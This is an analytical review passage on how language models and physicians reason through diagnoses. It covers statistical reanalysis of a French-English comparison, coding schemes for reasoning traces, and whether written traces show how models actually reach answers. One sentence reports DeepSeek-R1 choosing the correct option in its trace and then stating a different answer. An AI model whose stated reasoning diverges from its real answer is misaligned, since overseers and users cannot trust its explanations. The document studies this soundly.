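The four general-purpose models have median English scores between 16 and 18 in every category, and each model's median varies by at most one point across strategies. The lower quartiles are similar too. In every category, at least three-quarters of these models' English scores were 14 or higher, which is more than an answer with a wrong diagnosis can receive. So knowing a case's strategy label would hardly help predict which cases these models get wrong.

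BioMistral is a partial exception. Its lower quartile in English was 0 for forward chaining and algorithmic vignettes and 7 for the other three categories. A total score of 0 means that the model gave no usable response, so it failed to give one in roughly a quarter or more of the assessments in those two categories. The strategy may not be the reason, since BioMistral's lower quartile was also 0 in emergency medicine, psychiatry, internal medicine and lung disease. The vignettes it failed to answer may have been longer.

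The English results show no sign that algorithmic cases are harder for o3, the most capable model. The physicians gave it full marks in 75% of their assessments of algorithmic vignettes (21 of 28), compared with 54% for case recognition. In French, its share of full marks on algorithmic vignettes fell to 43% (12 of 28), a difference of only nine assessments.

### Whether the gap grows with the number of steps

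Bazoge and colleagues write that the language gap was largest for hypothetico-deductive and algorithmic cases, which "require more complex, multi-step inference". This fits Llama-405B, whose two largest gaps were in those categories, but not GPT-4-Turbo, which had no gap on algorithmic cases and a smaller gap on hypothetico-deductive cases than on case recognition. DeepSeek-R1 had a significant gap only on forward chaining.

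The researchers compared English with French within each strategy, but never compared one strategy with another. A significant gap in one category and a non-significant gap in another don't show that the two gaps differ, because the smaller category may have too few cases. Godolphin, Tweed and Fisher (2026), in *Introduction to Trial‐Level Subgroup Analysis*, illustrate this with an invented trial of a blood pressure drug. The drug reduces deaths by 27% in older patients and 29% in younger ones, but only the result for the larger, older group is statistically significant. A direct comparison of the two groups finds no evidence of a difference in the drug's effect (p = 0.89).

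The researchers report no language effect on the probabilistic cases for any model, but there were only 17 such cases. GPT-4-Turbo's gap on them was 0.85 points, larger than its significant gap of 0.54 on case recognition. The 95% confidence interval runs from −0.05 to 1.76, so the true gap could be zero or three times the one on case recognition.

Godolphin and colleagues recommend testing the differences between groups directly, and the published confidence intervals are enough for a rough version of one such test. Cochran's Q measures how widely the five gaps are spread, relative to how uncertain each one is:

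$$Q = \sum_i \frac{(d_i - \bar{d})^2}{s_i^2}$$

Here $d_i$ is the gap for strategy $i$, $s_i$ is its standard error (the width of the 95% interval divided by 3.92), and $\bar{d}$ is the average gap, weighted toward the more precise estimates. If the true gap were the same for all five strategies, Q would average 4. The second column below gives the resulting p-values. The third shows how much larger the average gap is for hypothetico-deductive and algorithmic cases than for cases in the other three categories.

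| Model | p-value for any difference between strategies | Extra gap on "multi-step" cases (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 0.04 | 0.41 (−0.01 to 0.84) |
| Llama-405B | 0.07 | 0.75 (0.18 to 1.31) |
| BioMistral-7B | 0.20 | 1.18 (0.17 to 2.19) |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 0.68 | −0.34 (−0.86 to 0.18) |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.72 | −0.07 (−0.65 to 0.50) |

With five models, one p-value of 0.04 is weak evidence that the gap depends on strategy. The last column somewhat supports the researchers' interpretation for Llama-405B and BioMistral, but the researchers seem to have proposed that grouping after seeing the results, which makes it easier to find a difference.

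The grouping is also questionable because forward chaining works step by step and so should count as multi-step. If it does, the extra gap shrinks from 0.75 to 0.27 points for Llama-405B, which could easily be chance, and disappears for o3. For BioMistral, the gap falls only to 0.93, though the interval then includes zero.

Specialty could also explain some of the pattern. Llama-405B and GPT-4-Turbo had their largest language gaps in fields such as endocrinology and emergency medicine, and small or no gaps in cardiology and psychiatry. If many algorithmic vignettes come from emergency medicine, where charts are common, the strategy label may partly reflect the specialty.

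The claim about multi-step inference would not have been difficult to test formally. Magdziarz Ibrahim-El-Nur and colleagues tested whether the effect of language differed between their six models and found strong evidence that it did (p < 0.001). The same kind of analysis would have worked with strategy in place of model.

### Why two physicians agreed so little about o3

Bazoge and colleagues measured agreement on the total score with an intraclass correlation, roughly the share of variation in scores that comes from real differences between answers. It was 0.82 for BioMistral's English answers, but 0.22 for o3's English answers and 0.15 for its French ones. The average over all models and both languages was 0.48.

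The physicians may have been just as careful with o3. Suppose their judgements of any one answer vary with a standard deviation of 1 point. If the quality of the answers varies with a standard deviation of 3 points, the correlation is 9 / (9 + 1), or 0.9. If almost every answer is excellent and quality varies by only half a point, the correlation is 0.25 / (0.25 + 1), or 0.2. The physicians judge equally well in both examples, but the correlation is lower in the second because the answers differ less in quality.

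This also helps explain the agreement of 0.97 in the Polish study. Magdziarz Ibrahim-El-Nur and colleagues apparently calculated it over all six models together, and the models' average scores ranged from about 10 to 19 out of 24. Physicians can easily agree on which answers are better when the quality varies that much.

Kappa also tends to fall towards zero when scores are near the maximum, because raters who nearly always give the same mark would often agree by chance. The physicians gave o3 the point for differential diagnosis in 95% of assessments. If each physician awarded it that often, they would agree by chance about 90.5% of the time. Their kappa in English was −0.02.

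The published figures are precise enough to reconstruct how the two physicians scored the answers. They gave the point in 95% of their ratings of the 180 answers, so they withheld it 18 times in total. A kappa of −0.02 is possible only if they never withheld it from the same answer, and one physician withheld it twice and the other 16 times. They therefore agreed on 162 of the 180 answers, or 90%. In French, kappa was exactly 0, almost certainly because one physician gave every answer the point while the other withheld it 17 times.

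*High Agreement and High Prevalence* (Zec, Soriani and colleagues, 2017) describes a similar case. Three evaluators sorted 57 clinical trials by whether the researchers had randomised individuals or whole communities. They agreed 84% of the time, but kappa was only 0.04, because nearly all the trials had randomised individuals and one evaluator never chose the other category.

Zec and colleagues recommend replacing kappa with a statistic called AC1, which estimates chance agreement differently. For o3's English answers, AC1 puts chance agreement at 2 × 0.95 × 0.05, or 9.5%, which gives:

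$$AC1 = \frac{0.90 - 0.095}{1 - 0.095} \approx 0.89$$

The same scores give a kappa of about zero and an AC1 of 0.89. AC1 better reflects how often the physicians gave the same mark. But a study of why models fail depends on the bad answers, and the two physicians never agreed that an answer should lose this point. The low kappa is therefore a useful sign that the data can't show which of o3's differential diagnoses were inadequate.

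They agreed somewhat better on how correct o3's final diagnosis was, with kappas of 0.38 in English and 0.32 in French. The mark runs from 0 to 3, so these kappas give partial credit for near agreement.

### How to test strategy as a predictor

Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) offer a useful template for a better test in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*. They used a language model to rate 16,108 test questions on 18 scales for how much each question demands of, for example, logical reasoning or knowledge of social science. They then trained a simple program to predict whether a particular model would answer a question correctly, using these ratings and one for how hard the answer is to guess.

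Given two questions it hadn't seen, one that a model got right and one that the model got wrong, the program rated the model as more likely to succeed on the first about 84% of the time, averaged over 15 models. Guessing would give 50%. The figure was still 81% for kinds of task absent from the program's training.

To apply this to diagnosis, at least two physicians would rate how much each of the five strategies would help with each vignette, without seeing any model's answer or each other's ratings. Ratings avoid forcing a mixed case into one category. If the researchers prefer labels, they could allow several per vignette and use the version of kappa designed for multiple labels in *Measuring agreement among several raters*. That paper advises checking agreement on each category separately, because good agreement on common labels can hide poor agreement on a rare one.

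Answers should be scored on whether the final diagnosis is wrong, rather than on a total that mixes accuracy with style. The cases would have to be hard enough for current models to fail a fair number of them, and each model should answer each case several times, since its answers vary.

The analysis also has to account for other things that make a case difficult:

- the specialty and how rare the disease is
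- the length of the vignette
- how much information it gives, since Mass General Brigham found that this strongly affected the performance of 21 models
- how many physicians diagnose the case correctly

Length needs particular attention with algorithmic cases. Zhou and colleagues point out that a question with ten simple sums is harder to get entirely right than a question with one, though it requires no more mathematical ability. A model may make errors on a chart with ten easy branches for the same reason.

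Researchers would first train a program to predict failures from these other features alone, and then add the strategy ratings. If the ratings improve its predictions for vignettes about diseases that weren't in its training, they contain information about which cases models fail. If they don't, any differences between categories probably come from the other features.

Researchers could get stronger evidence by rewriting each patient's case to suit different strategies. One version of the breathless woman's case could suit case recognition by describing a textbook clot. Another could give only the YEARS items and her D-dimer, and a third could give the frequency of clots and the accuracy of each test. All three could end with the same question, such as whether she needs a scan. The disease and specialty would also be the same, so they couldn't explain a difference in failures. The versions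 would still contain different evidence, so physicians would need to answer them too, to show whether one was harder for everyone.

Such a study would need many more cases than the Nantes one. If a model fails 10% of case-recognition vignettes and 20% of algorithmic ones, researchers need about 200 separate vignettes of each kind for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. With 57 and 14 vignettes and an overall failure rate of about 20%, the two failure rates would have to differ by about 33 percentage points for researchers to have the same chance.

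## Sorting the models' own reasoning traces, 2025 and 2026

Bazoge and colleagues labelled the cases but not the models' answers. An obvious next step is to label the answers too, as the Calgary judges did with physicians' explanations. A non-exhaustive search of PubMed and a large preprint archive in December 2026 found no study that had done this with all five strategies. Researchers have sorted traces by other features, such as whether the model checks its work, and their methods show what a five-way scheme would need.

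### What a coder has to decide

A coder must choose whether to label the whole trace, each step, or the links between steps. *Apriel-Reasoner* (2026), a paper on training models to reason, prompts a language model to give every step exactly one label. *ReasoningFlow* (2026) labels the links instead. A link is forward chaining if one statement follows from earlier ones, and backward chaining if it breaks a goal into its requirements.

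Each label also needs markers that a coder can see in the text. In *Apriel-Reasoner*, "to reach X, we need..." marks backward chaining. The labels also have exclusions. For example, checking a result is verification, but abandoning an approach after a failed check is backtracking.

Coders also need a rule for mixed strategies, since physicians often combine them. Counting sentences would favour the wordier strategies, because recognising a disease can take one sentence and testing four candidates can take ten. Recording every strategy that appears is safer.

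Finally, at least two people have to apply the scheme separately and reach similar results. This is much harder when they are judging how a model reasoned than when they are judging whether its diagnosis was correct. Savage and colleagues' raters agreed closely on correctness, with a kappa of 0.93 for GPT-3.5's diagnoses and 0.98 for GPT-4's.

The scheme below is an illustration, and nobody has tested whether raters agree when they use it. Raters check each sentence of a trace for markers and give the trace every label whose marker appears.

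| Strategy | Marker | Not if |
|---|---|---|
| Case recognition | The findings lead straight to a diagnosis, or the text compares the patient with an earlier patient or a typical picture | An intermediate conclusion comes first |
| Hypothetico-deductive | The text names candidates and keeps or drops them because of specific findings | It lists candidates without testing them |
| Forward chaining | A finding leads to an intermediate conclusion, which leads to the diagnosis | The steps only explain a diagnosis already given |
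| Algorithmic | The text follows a named chart or a fixed series of yes-or-no questions | It dismisses alternatives in no set order |
| Probabilistic | The text gives a starting probability and revises it | It only uses words such as "likely" |

### Three answers to one case

GPT-4's answers about the woman who caught histoplasmosis while hiking in Mississippi are a good test case for sorting reasoning. GPT-4 reached the correct diagnosis with every prompt, so someone classifying the reasoning can compare the answers without being biased by differences in correctness.

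The differential answer is the easiest to code. It first lists bacterial pneumonia, an allergic reaction to the mould *Aspergillus*, tuberculosis and histoplasmosis as possible diagnoses. It then compares histoplasmosis with the woman's symptoms and test results, and rules out the *Aspergillus* reaction because it doesn't fit the fungus in her lungs. The answer therefore fits the hypothetico-deductive label, although it doesn't mention pneumonia or tuberculosis again.

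One of the tests is also faulty. GPT-4 wrote that the fungus grows as threads called hyphae in the environment and turns into yeast in the body. It also wrote that the fluid from the woman's lungs matched histoplasmosis, but the fluid contained hyphae, which by GPT-4's own account should count against the disease. (The exam question itself may be wrong.) The label therefore shows that the answer has the form of a hypothesis test, but not that the test was sound.

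The other two answers are harder to tell apart. Savage's intuitive prompt roughly corresponds to case recognition and the analytic prompt to forward chaining. In the intuitive answer, GPT-4 listed the woman's symptoms and her hike, then wrote that her test results suggested a fungal infection, most likely *Histoplasma*. In the analytic answer, it wrote that the symptoms and the hike suggested a fungal infection, and that the fungus in her lungs was consistent with *Histoplasma*. It explained how the mould turns into yeast and how immune cells engulf it only after naming the fungus.

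Both answers go from findings to a fungal infection to *Histoplasma*. Their labels depend on what the coder requires for forward chaining:

| Requirement for forward chaining | Intuitive answer | Analytic answer |
|---|---|---|
| An intermediate conclusion before the diagnosis | Forward chaining | Forward chaining |
| A mechanism before the diagnosis | Case recognition | Case recognition |
| A mechanism anywhere in the answer | Case recognition | Forward chaining |

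All three requirements are reasonable readings of "applying causal or conditional rules", but only the last one separates the answers in the way the prompts were designed to. It does so because of the sentences after the diagnosis, which start with the disease and go on to the findings, as in the prompt's solved example.

Small coding decisions can change how an answer is classified. In the table, naming the fungus counts as naming the diagnosis. If a coder required the word "histoplasmosis" instead, the analytic answer would count as forward chaining in the second row too, because the word first appears at the end of the sentence about mould turning into yeast.

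The case recognition label is especially weak here, because neither answer compares the woman with an earlier patient or a typical picture of the disease. They get the label only because they lack the required steps. GPT-4's answer to the ordinary step-by-step prompt comes closest to describing a typical picture when it calls the fungus's features "characteristic of" *Histoplasma*.

### Turning traces into networks

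A larger study, Nisarg Patel's *Clinical Reasoning Graphs* (2026), compared traces without using strategy labels. (This is not the Patel who studied cardiologists in 1986.) Five models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, each diagnosed 50 difficult hospital cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, once with each of three prompts. Patel turned the resulting 750 traces into networks of findings and diagnoses.

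GPT-5.4 read each trace and drew the network, which could contain five types of node:

- clinical features, such as a symptom or a laboratory value
- diagnoses, with the model's stated probability for each
- semantic qualifiers, which are general descriptions such as "acute-onset"
- discriminating features, which help to separate one diagnosis from another
- evidence references, such as a guideline or a study

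Seven types of link connect the nodes. A feature can support a diagnosis, count against it, distinguish between two diagnoses or trigger a reconsideration. The other three types record whether the reconsideration promoted a diagnosis, demoted it or left it unchanged.

In one trace, the model began by giving idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring of the lungs with no known cause, a probability of 60%. Nodules, swollen lymph nodes and the location of the scarring counted against it and supported sarcoidosis, an inflammatory disease. Because of these features, the model reconsidered and raised the probability of sarcoidosis to 65%. A coder using the five strategies would probably call this hypothetico-deductive, with some probabilistic reasoning.

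Patel, a physician, compared 30 of the networks with the original traces and judged 98.4% of the links correct. The networks also included about 95% of the reasoning relationships in the text. No one else repeated this check.

Patel tested whether models reuse something like an illness script for similar patients. If they do, a model's networks for related cases should resemble each other more than its networks for unrelated cases. On a scale from 0 to 1, average similarity was 0.475 within groups of related cases and 0.472 between groups. None of the 15 combinations of model and prompt showed a significant difference after correction for multiple tests.

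Patel also compared different models' networks for the same case. Similarity was 0.488 when both models were right and 0.484 when both were wrong, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

### What the similarity score measures

These results seem to show that models reason inconsistently, but the score says very little about medical content. It combines five components, shown here for related cases with one of the three prompts:

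| Component | Weight | Similarity | Contribution to the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mix of link types | 0.35 | 0.875 | 0.306 |
| Diagnoses | 0.30 | 0.004 | 0.001 |
| Clinical features | 0.15 | 0.002 | 0.000 |
| Semantic qualifiers | 0.10 | about 0.5 | 0.051 |
| Share of links that discriminate | 0.10 | 0.976 | 0.098 |
| Total | 1.00 | | 0.456 |

Two measures of the network's form, the mix of links and the share of links that discriminate, supply 89% of the score. Most of the rest comes from the qualifiers, because about half of the pairs had none and such pairs count as identical on that component. Shared diagnoses and features contribute about 0.3%. When Patel shuffled the node labels, which destroys the medical content, the score was 0.466, slightly higher than for the related cases.

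Comparing two models on the same case points to the same problem. Two models that correctly diagnosed the same patient must have shared at least the diagnosis, and probably many findings. Yet the average similarity between their networks was only 0.013 higher than between one model's networks for different patients in a related group.

Part of the reason is how the score measures shared content. It divides the number of items that two networks share by the number of distinct items in the two combined. Two networks with ten features each, two of them shared, would score 2/18, or about 0.11. The basic version counts only identical labels as shared, so "fever" and "temperature of 38.5°C" are different features. Matching labels with similar meanings raised the overlap in features only from 0.002 to 0.003, though the matching rule was fairly strict.

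Patel also calculated a score from content alone, which was 0.0021 for related cases and 0.0006 for unrelated ones. Related cases scored higher in all 15 combinations of model and prompt, and seven of the differences were significant after correction, so the traces do share slightly more content when the cases are related. But the measure is unreliable and would miss much of any real similarity. When GPT-5.4 extracted the same trace twice, the two networks scored only 0.43 on content, and when Claude Opus 4.7 did the second extraction, they scored 0.125.

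*MedCaseReasoning* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) used a looser method and found more overlap between clinicians' and models' accounts of a case. A language model judged whether each reason in a clinician's published case report also appeared in a model's trace. DeepSeek-R1's traces included 64% of the reasons.

The groups of related cases are also broad. Patel sorted the cases by organ system and divided some groups further, but left five lung cases together. A physician's script for a lung clot has little in common with the one for sarcoidosis, so script theory doesn't predict much overlap in such a group.

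The results on form may be more relevant to strategy. The mix of links was about as similar for unrelated cases (0.881) as for related ones (0.875), so a coder might well give most of these traces the same label. However, the prompts encouraged this similarity. One asked for a differential diagnosis with probabilities, and the other two told the model to challenge its leading diagnosis. GPT-5.4 also had to connect every node it drew, which would make the networks look more alike.

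### Whether experts would look more consistent

Patel writes that experts are consistent across cases and the models are not, but no physicians diagnosed the 50 cases. Research on physicians suggests that their accounts might not cluster much either.

Residents who learned the same tree of causes for low sodium would probably produce similar networks for two patients with that problem. Physicians who rely on memories of individual patients would not, since the remembered patient may resemble the new one in age or occupation rather than disease. Dermatologists also have difficulty predicting their colleagues' errors, which suggests that experts differ a good deal from one another.

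Experts also leave out steps. A cardiologist who writes "pulmonary infarct" instead of a chain of mechanisms produces a network with fewer nodes, which leaves fewer chances for overlap. Two accounts could look different because one physician explained more, even if both had thought of the same disease for the same reason.

The Calgary gastroenterologists' usual strategy varied with the complaint, which is some evidence that experts use similar strategies for similar complaints. But this concerns the form of their reasoning, and Patel's form components didn't separate related cases from unrelated ones at all. It would be interesting to know whether physicians' networks would separate the same cases.

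The published hospital cases usually include a physician's discussion of the possible diagnoses, so researchers could extract networks from these discussions. But different physicians discuss different cases, and they write for publication. A fairer comparison would have several physicians think aloud through all 50 cases.

*Process-Oriented, Behaviorally Anchored Assessment of Clinical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Agha, Jalil and colleagues, 2026) describes a plan for a smaller comparison. Medical students answered five vignettes in the first half of 2026. The researchers plan to give the same vignettes to five expert clinicians and to six models, each run with extended reasoning on and off. Raters will score the quality of the written reasoning, not which strategy it follows. Language models will take over the scoring only if their agreement with human raters reaches a weighted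 kappa of at least 0.60, a measure that gives partial credit for near agreement, and also passes a second test. The researchers expect results in winter 2027.

### Revising a diagnosis or repeating it

In *MamaReason*, Adewuyi, Adepoju and colleagues (2026) describe three behaviours in the traces of a model they trained on maternal and child health. In evidence-sensitive deliberation, the model uses details of the case to compare alternatives. In hypothesis revision, it changes its interpretation after reconsidering the evidence. In rehearsal, it repeats the same diagnoses without adding anything.

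One case involved a two-day-old baby who had been slow to pass a first stool. The model considered Hirschsprung disease, in which part of the bowel lacks nerves, and then noted that the baby was feeding well and had passed stool after mild treatment. These signs fitted a simple plug of stool better, so the model switched to that diagnosis. It then went back and forth between the two, and its final answer was Hirschsprung disease, which was wrong.

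In another case, the model repeatedly chose gastroschisis, a gap in the abdominal wall through which a baby's bowel protrudes. Each time it raised the possibility of another diagnosis, and once it suggested omphalocele, a similar defect in which a sac covers the bowel, but rejected it without citing a finding. This was only rehearsal, though a coder looking only for a candidate and a rejection would call it hypothesis testing. A hypothetico-deductive label must therefore require a finding that bears on the candidate.

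Adewuyi and colleagues illustrated these behaviours but didn't count them. They did count explicit choices, using a fixed list of phrases such as "let's go with". One version of the model failed to give a usable answer within its word limit in 94 of 434 cases. The researchers used the phrases to identify a chosen diagnosis in 75 of these. When they had the model finish, it gave the same diagnosis in 67.

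The chosen diagnosis appeared at least twice near the end of 71 of the 75 unfinished traces and 338 of the 340 finished ones. Without the finished traces as a control group, this repetition could be mistaken for a sign of a model going in circles. Repeated *choices* distinguished the groups much better, appearing in 35 of the unfinished traces and 15 of the finished ones.

Human judgements were less reliable. Two clinicians reviewed 35 traces for "overthinking". A trace qualified only if it went through the alternatives at least three times without new information and the clinician could quote a passage as proof. The clinicians agreed on 22 traces, when chance would produce agreement on about 18 (kappa 0.22). The researchers had chosen many failed cases, so agreement might differ in an ordinary sample. Still, clinicians who disagree this often about whether a model is repeating itself will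 probably also struggle to agree on whether it recognised a disease or inferred it.

### When the question supplies the strategy

In *Medical Reasoning in LLMs*, Moëll, Sand Aronsson and Akbar (2025) examined DeepSeek-R1's reasoning traces for 100 multiple-choice exam questions, 93 of which it answered correctly. They describe one correct trace, about a pregnant woman with a burning sensation when urinating, as hypothetico-deductive. DeepSeek-R1 did test hypotheses when it distinguished a bladder infection from a kidney infection, but most of the trace was about choosing an antibiotic. It rejected three of the four options and picked the remaining one.

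A multiple-choice question supplies the candidates, so almost any careful answer will include them and reasons for rejecting them. The label may therefore reflect the exam format as much as the model. Researchers who want to identify strategies should use open questions, as Savage and colleagues did.

The study mainly looked for errors, and only one clinician assessed the medical reasoning. In one of the seven wrong answers, DeepSeek-R1 settled on the correct option in its trace and then gave a different one. Traces for wrong answers averaged 8,118 characters, compared with 3,648 for correct answers. A longer trace has more room for every marker, so if coders found more hypothesis testing in the traces for wrong answers, the reason might be only that harder questions produce longer traces.

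### Deduction, induction and abduction

Other researchers use the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce's three types of reasoning. Deduction applies a rule to a case, induction derives a rule from many cases, and abduction infers the most plausible explanation for an observation. *Aligning Clinical Needs and AI Capabilities* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2026) assigns these types to medical tasks rather than to traces. It treats interpreting a test result as deduction, predicting length of hospital stay as induction, and diagnosis as abduction.

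Classifying whole traces by type of inference can't distinguish one diagnostic strategy from another, because all five strategies lead to an explanation for the patient's findings. The types are also difficult to apply to individual steps. For example, a model might write that a patient has a high fever and so probably has an infection. This is deduction if the unstated rule is "high fever indicates infection", but abduction if the rule is "infection causes fever". The coder has to supply the missing rule to choose a label.

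Peng and colleagues run into this difficulty themselves. Their example of deduction goes from fever to infection, as a diagnosing physician does. They present their example of abduction as diagnostic reasoning, but it goes from a known infection to a probable fever.

Sim and Chen apply such labels to whole models and list DeepSeek-R1 under deductive reasoning. Moëll and colleagues called one DeepSeek-R1 trace hypothetico-deductive. The two labels don't necessarily conflict, but a physician can't use either to predict what the model will do with the next patient.

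### Codes from outside medicine

The best evidence that a code applied to reasoning traces can identify something important comes from a study that used a number puzzle. In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) studied four behaviours: verification, backtracking, setting subgoals and backward chaining. They chose these behaviours partly for being easy to identify in text, and used GPT-4o-mini to code the traces.

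The researchers trained two small models, Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, to reach a target number by doing arithmetic on given numbers. For example, 25, 30, 3 and 4 can make 32 as (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. After the same training, Qwen solved about 60% of the puzzles and Llama about 30%. Qwen had shown more of the four behaviours before training. When the researchers trained Llama on examples of these behaviours before the puzzle training, it improved about as much as Qwen, even if every example had a wrong answer. Examples filled with meaningless text of the same length didn't help.

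Gandhi and colleagues changed the behaviour and then measured the effect, which gives them stronger evidence than any study of diagnostic strategies in models has. But their study also shows how a marker can disappear. Early in training, Qwen wrote out its checks, for example that a result was too high. Later it tried one solution after another until one worked, without commenting on the failures. A coder would record less verification, although Qwen was still rejecting wrong solutions.

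In *Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning and Their Manifestation in LLMs*, Li, Kargupta and colleagues (2025) use a much longer list of 28 elements. They compared about 192,000 traces from 18 models with 1,346 think-aloud protocols from people. People's accounts tended to become incoherent when they reasoned incorrectly, but the models' incorrect traces were still highly coherent. A coherent trace is therefore weak evidence that a model's answer is right.

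Their list includes pattern recognition, forward chaining and backward chaining, but has no separate element for revising probabilities. The shared names can also mislead, since backward chaining here means the method MYCIN used, not proposing a diagnosis early. If a model suspects a clot, notes that the woman's calf isn't swollen and turns to pneumonia, a coder using the general terms would probably record verification and then backtracking. Researchers would have to define hypothetico-deductive reasoning as a sequence of such codes.

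### Which strategies have usable markers

Probabilistic reasoning has the clearest markers, which are a starting probability and later revisions to it. A coder can also check the arithmetic, but the model may not have used the stated numbers to reach its diagnosis, as GPT-4's Bayesian answer suggested.

Algorithmic reasoning should be fairly easy to identify when the trace names a flowchart. A trace that follows YEARS, an algorithm for suspected pulmonary embolism, would include the three clinical items, the D-dimer value and the correct cutoff for that value, and a reader could compare each with the published flowchart. Without a named flowchart, a series of exclusions looks much like hypothesis testing.

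Coders can identify hypothetico-deductive reasoning if they require a trace to include findings that count for or against each candidate diagnosis. Even then, many traces will qualify because the prompt included an instruction to give a differential diagnosis or a list of answer options. The label is more informative when a model tests alternatives without being told to.

Forward chaining is harder to code. Coders might apply the label consistently if they agreed to require an intermediate conclusion before the diagnosis. But that rule puts GPT-4's intuitive and analytic answers in the same category, and would miss any reasoning whose middle steps the model didn't write down.

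Nothing in a trace reliably marks case recognition. A physician might mention a similar patient from last winter, but a language model has no past patients to recall, and phrases such as "classic presentation" can appear in any kind of explanation. In practice, the label would go to short answers with no visible steps. Models trained to write at length before answering would then rarely receive it, even if their diagnosis was fixed before the first word.

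## Whether a written trace shows how the answer was reached

A model may reach a diagnosis before it writes any of its trace. A researcher could then label the trace correctly and still be wrong about how the model reached its answer. Psychologists have argued since the 1970s about whether people's accounts of their own reasoning have the same problem.

### People explaining their own judgments

*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) argued that people have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their judgments. When asked why they did something, people think of a plausible cause, much as an onlooker would, and report that. They are right when the real cause happens to be obvious.

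Much of the evidence came from experiments that changed people's behaviour without their noticing. In one, by Valins and Ray, people who feared snakes watched slides while listening to what they believed was their own heartbeat. The sound sped up before electric shocks but never for pictures of snakes. These people later went closer to a live boa constrictor than others who thought the sounds meant nothing. But their answers about how much they feared snakes did not change.

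In another experiment, by Bem and McConnell, people wrote essays against their own opinions and then shifted towards the view they had argued for. They said they had held the new opinion all along, although the researchers had recorded their old one a week earlier.

These experiments are about fears and opinions, but a physician working through a difficult case is thinking more deliberately. Ericsson and Simon (1980), in *Verbal Reports as Data*, replied that the accuracy of a report depends on how researchers obtain it. People can report what is in short-term memory, the few things they are attending to. Someone multiplying 17 by 45 in their head has to hold intermediate results such as 315, and can say them aloud with little effect on the calculation. Someone adding 3 and 4 remembers the answer, so there are no steps to report. Reports go wrong when researchers ask for the steps anyway,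 because the person has to infer them.

On this theory, the best reports are those people make while working, without having to explain themselves, because explaining brings in information they weren't attending to. Leading questions are also a problem because someone can answer "yes" to "Did you use X?" without remembering anything they did. An unprompted mention of X is better evidence that they used it.

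Neither side's theory predicts that a physician who recognised a disease will be able to describe how. Ericsson and Simon note that recognition can take as little as a twentieth of a second and that its intermediate stages never reach short-term memory. Other kinds of thinking become similar after long practice. Nisbett and Wilson borrow the example of recalling your mother's maiden name, which simply comes to mind.

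Suppose the breathless woman's physician recognises a clot because of an earlier patient. When a researcher later asks whether the physician considered alternatives, the physician says yes, and explains that pneumonia was less likely because the symptoms began suddenly and she had no fever. Both findings are real and favour a clot, and medical schools teach physicians to reason this way. For Nisbett and Wilson, the physician is describing how a good diagnostician would plausibly have reached the answer. For Ericsson and Simon, the researcher has asked a leading question about a process the physician has no memory of. The physician may be sincere, like the residents who misread a heart tracing because of a banker they had seen earlier.

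By Ericsson and Simon's criteria, the think-aloud protocols from Michigan State are the most reliable evidence of the reasoning process, followed by the McMaster participants' comments on a video, and then by the explanations the Calgary gastroenterologists gave after the whole test. Eva, Norman and Brooks made a similar objection to explanations in their 2002 critique of forward reasoning. Ericsson and Simon's theory would also explain why Boshuizen and Schmidt's family physicians mentioned so little biology until they had to explain the case.

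Even a good think-aloud protocol doesn't fully show how a physician reached a diagnosis. A physician who says "this could be pneumonia" before deciding was almost certainly considering pneumonia, but might have reached the same diagnosis even without considering it. If the physician doesn't mention an earlier patient, that is hardly evidence that no earlier patient influenced the diagnosis.

### A diagnosis the model had not yet named

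A reasoning trace resembles a think-aloud protocol because the model writes it before the answer. It may be better evidence of how the answer was reached, since every word the model writes becomes part of the input for the next one. But the model also does many calculations to produce each word, and none of them appear in the text.

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, examined some of this calculation in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model made by their employer, Anthropic. They gave the model the case of a 32-year-old woman who was 30 weeks pregnant, with severe pain under her right ribs, a mild headache and nausea. Her blood pressure was 162/98 and her liver enzymes were slightly raised. They asked it which one other symptom to ask about.

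The model answered "visual disturbances", and its other likely answer was protein in the urine. Both are signs of preeclampsia, a dangerous disorder of pregnancy that involves high blood pressure. The prompt didn't mention preeclampsia, and the model had not yet written the word.

The researchers broke the model's internal activity down into features, patterns that often correspond to a recognisable concept. They identified each feature by looking at which texts activated it. Some of the features active in this case normally responded most strongly to the word "preeclampsia", and others to discussions of the disease or its symptoms.

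They then drew an attribution graph, a map of how features influence one another and the model's next word. The patient's findings activated the preeclampsia features, with pregnancy contributing most and blood pressure second. The findings also activated features for disorders of the gallbladder and bile ducts, which can cause pain in the same place. The preeclampsia features activated features for other signs of that disease, including the two likely answers.

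A graph like this is only a hypothesis about the model, so the researchers tested it by suppressing the preeclampsia features. This switched off the features for the condition's symptoms, and the model's most likely question changed to whether the woman had a decreased appetite, a common symptom of gallbladder disorders.

When the researchers removed a candidate diagnosis from the model's internal representations, its next question changed. This is more direct evidence than any think-aloud protocol offers. The model seems to have represented a leading diagnosis and a rival before naming either, and to have used the leading one to choose what to ask, which is roughly the first half of hypothetico-deductive reasoning.

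Nobody told the model whether the woman's vision was normal, so the experiment can't show whether the model would have kept or dropped preeclampsia after learning the answer. The model also may not have chosen the question to test that diagnosis. It could have gone from the findings to preeclampsia, and then to another of its symptoms, without considering whether that symptom would distinguish preeclampsia from a gallbladder disorder.

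Lindsey and colleagues had the same doubt about another case, a 45-year-old man with fatigue, breathlessness and swollen ankles. The model asked about chest pain, a good way to distinguish heart failure from a sudden loss of blood flow to the heart. But they couldn't tell from the graph whether the model had compared how likely chest pain was in each condition.

The step from the pregnant woman's findings to preeclampsia could also count as case recognition. In 1985, Christine McGuire raised the same possibility about physicians' first hypotheses. The woman had textbook symptoms. Lindsey and colleagues also stress that the graph covers only part of what the model did. In other prompts, the model seemed to use many rules of thumb at once, some less medically sound.

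After choosing its question, the model wrote that the case strongly suggested preeclampsia. Although this explanation came afterward, it correctly named the diagnosis that had led to the choice. Nisbett and Wilson acknowledged that people's explanations are sometimes right too. However, the sentence that Lindsey and colleagues quote doesn't mention the gallbladder, so a coder who read only that sentence would miss the rival diagnosis.

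### Working back from a suggested answer

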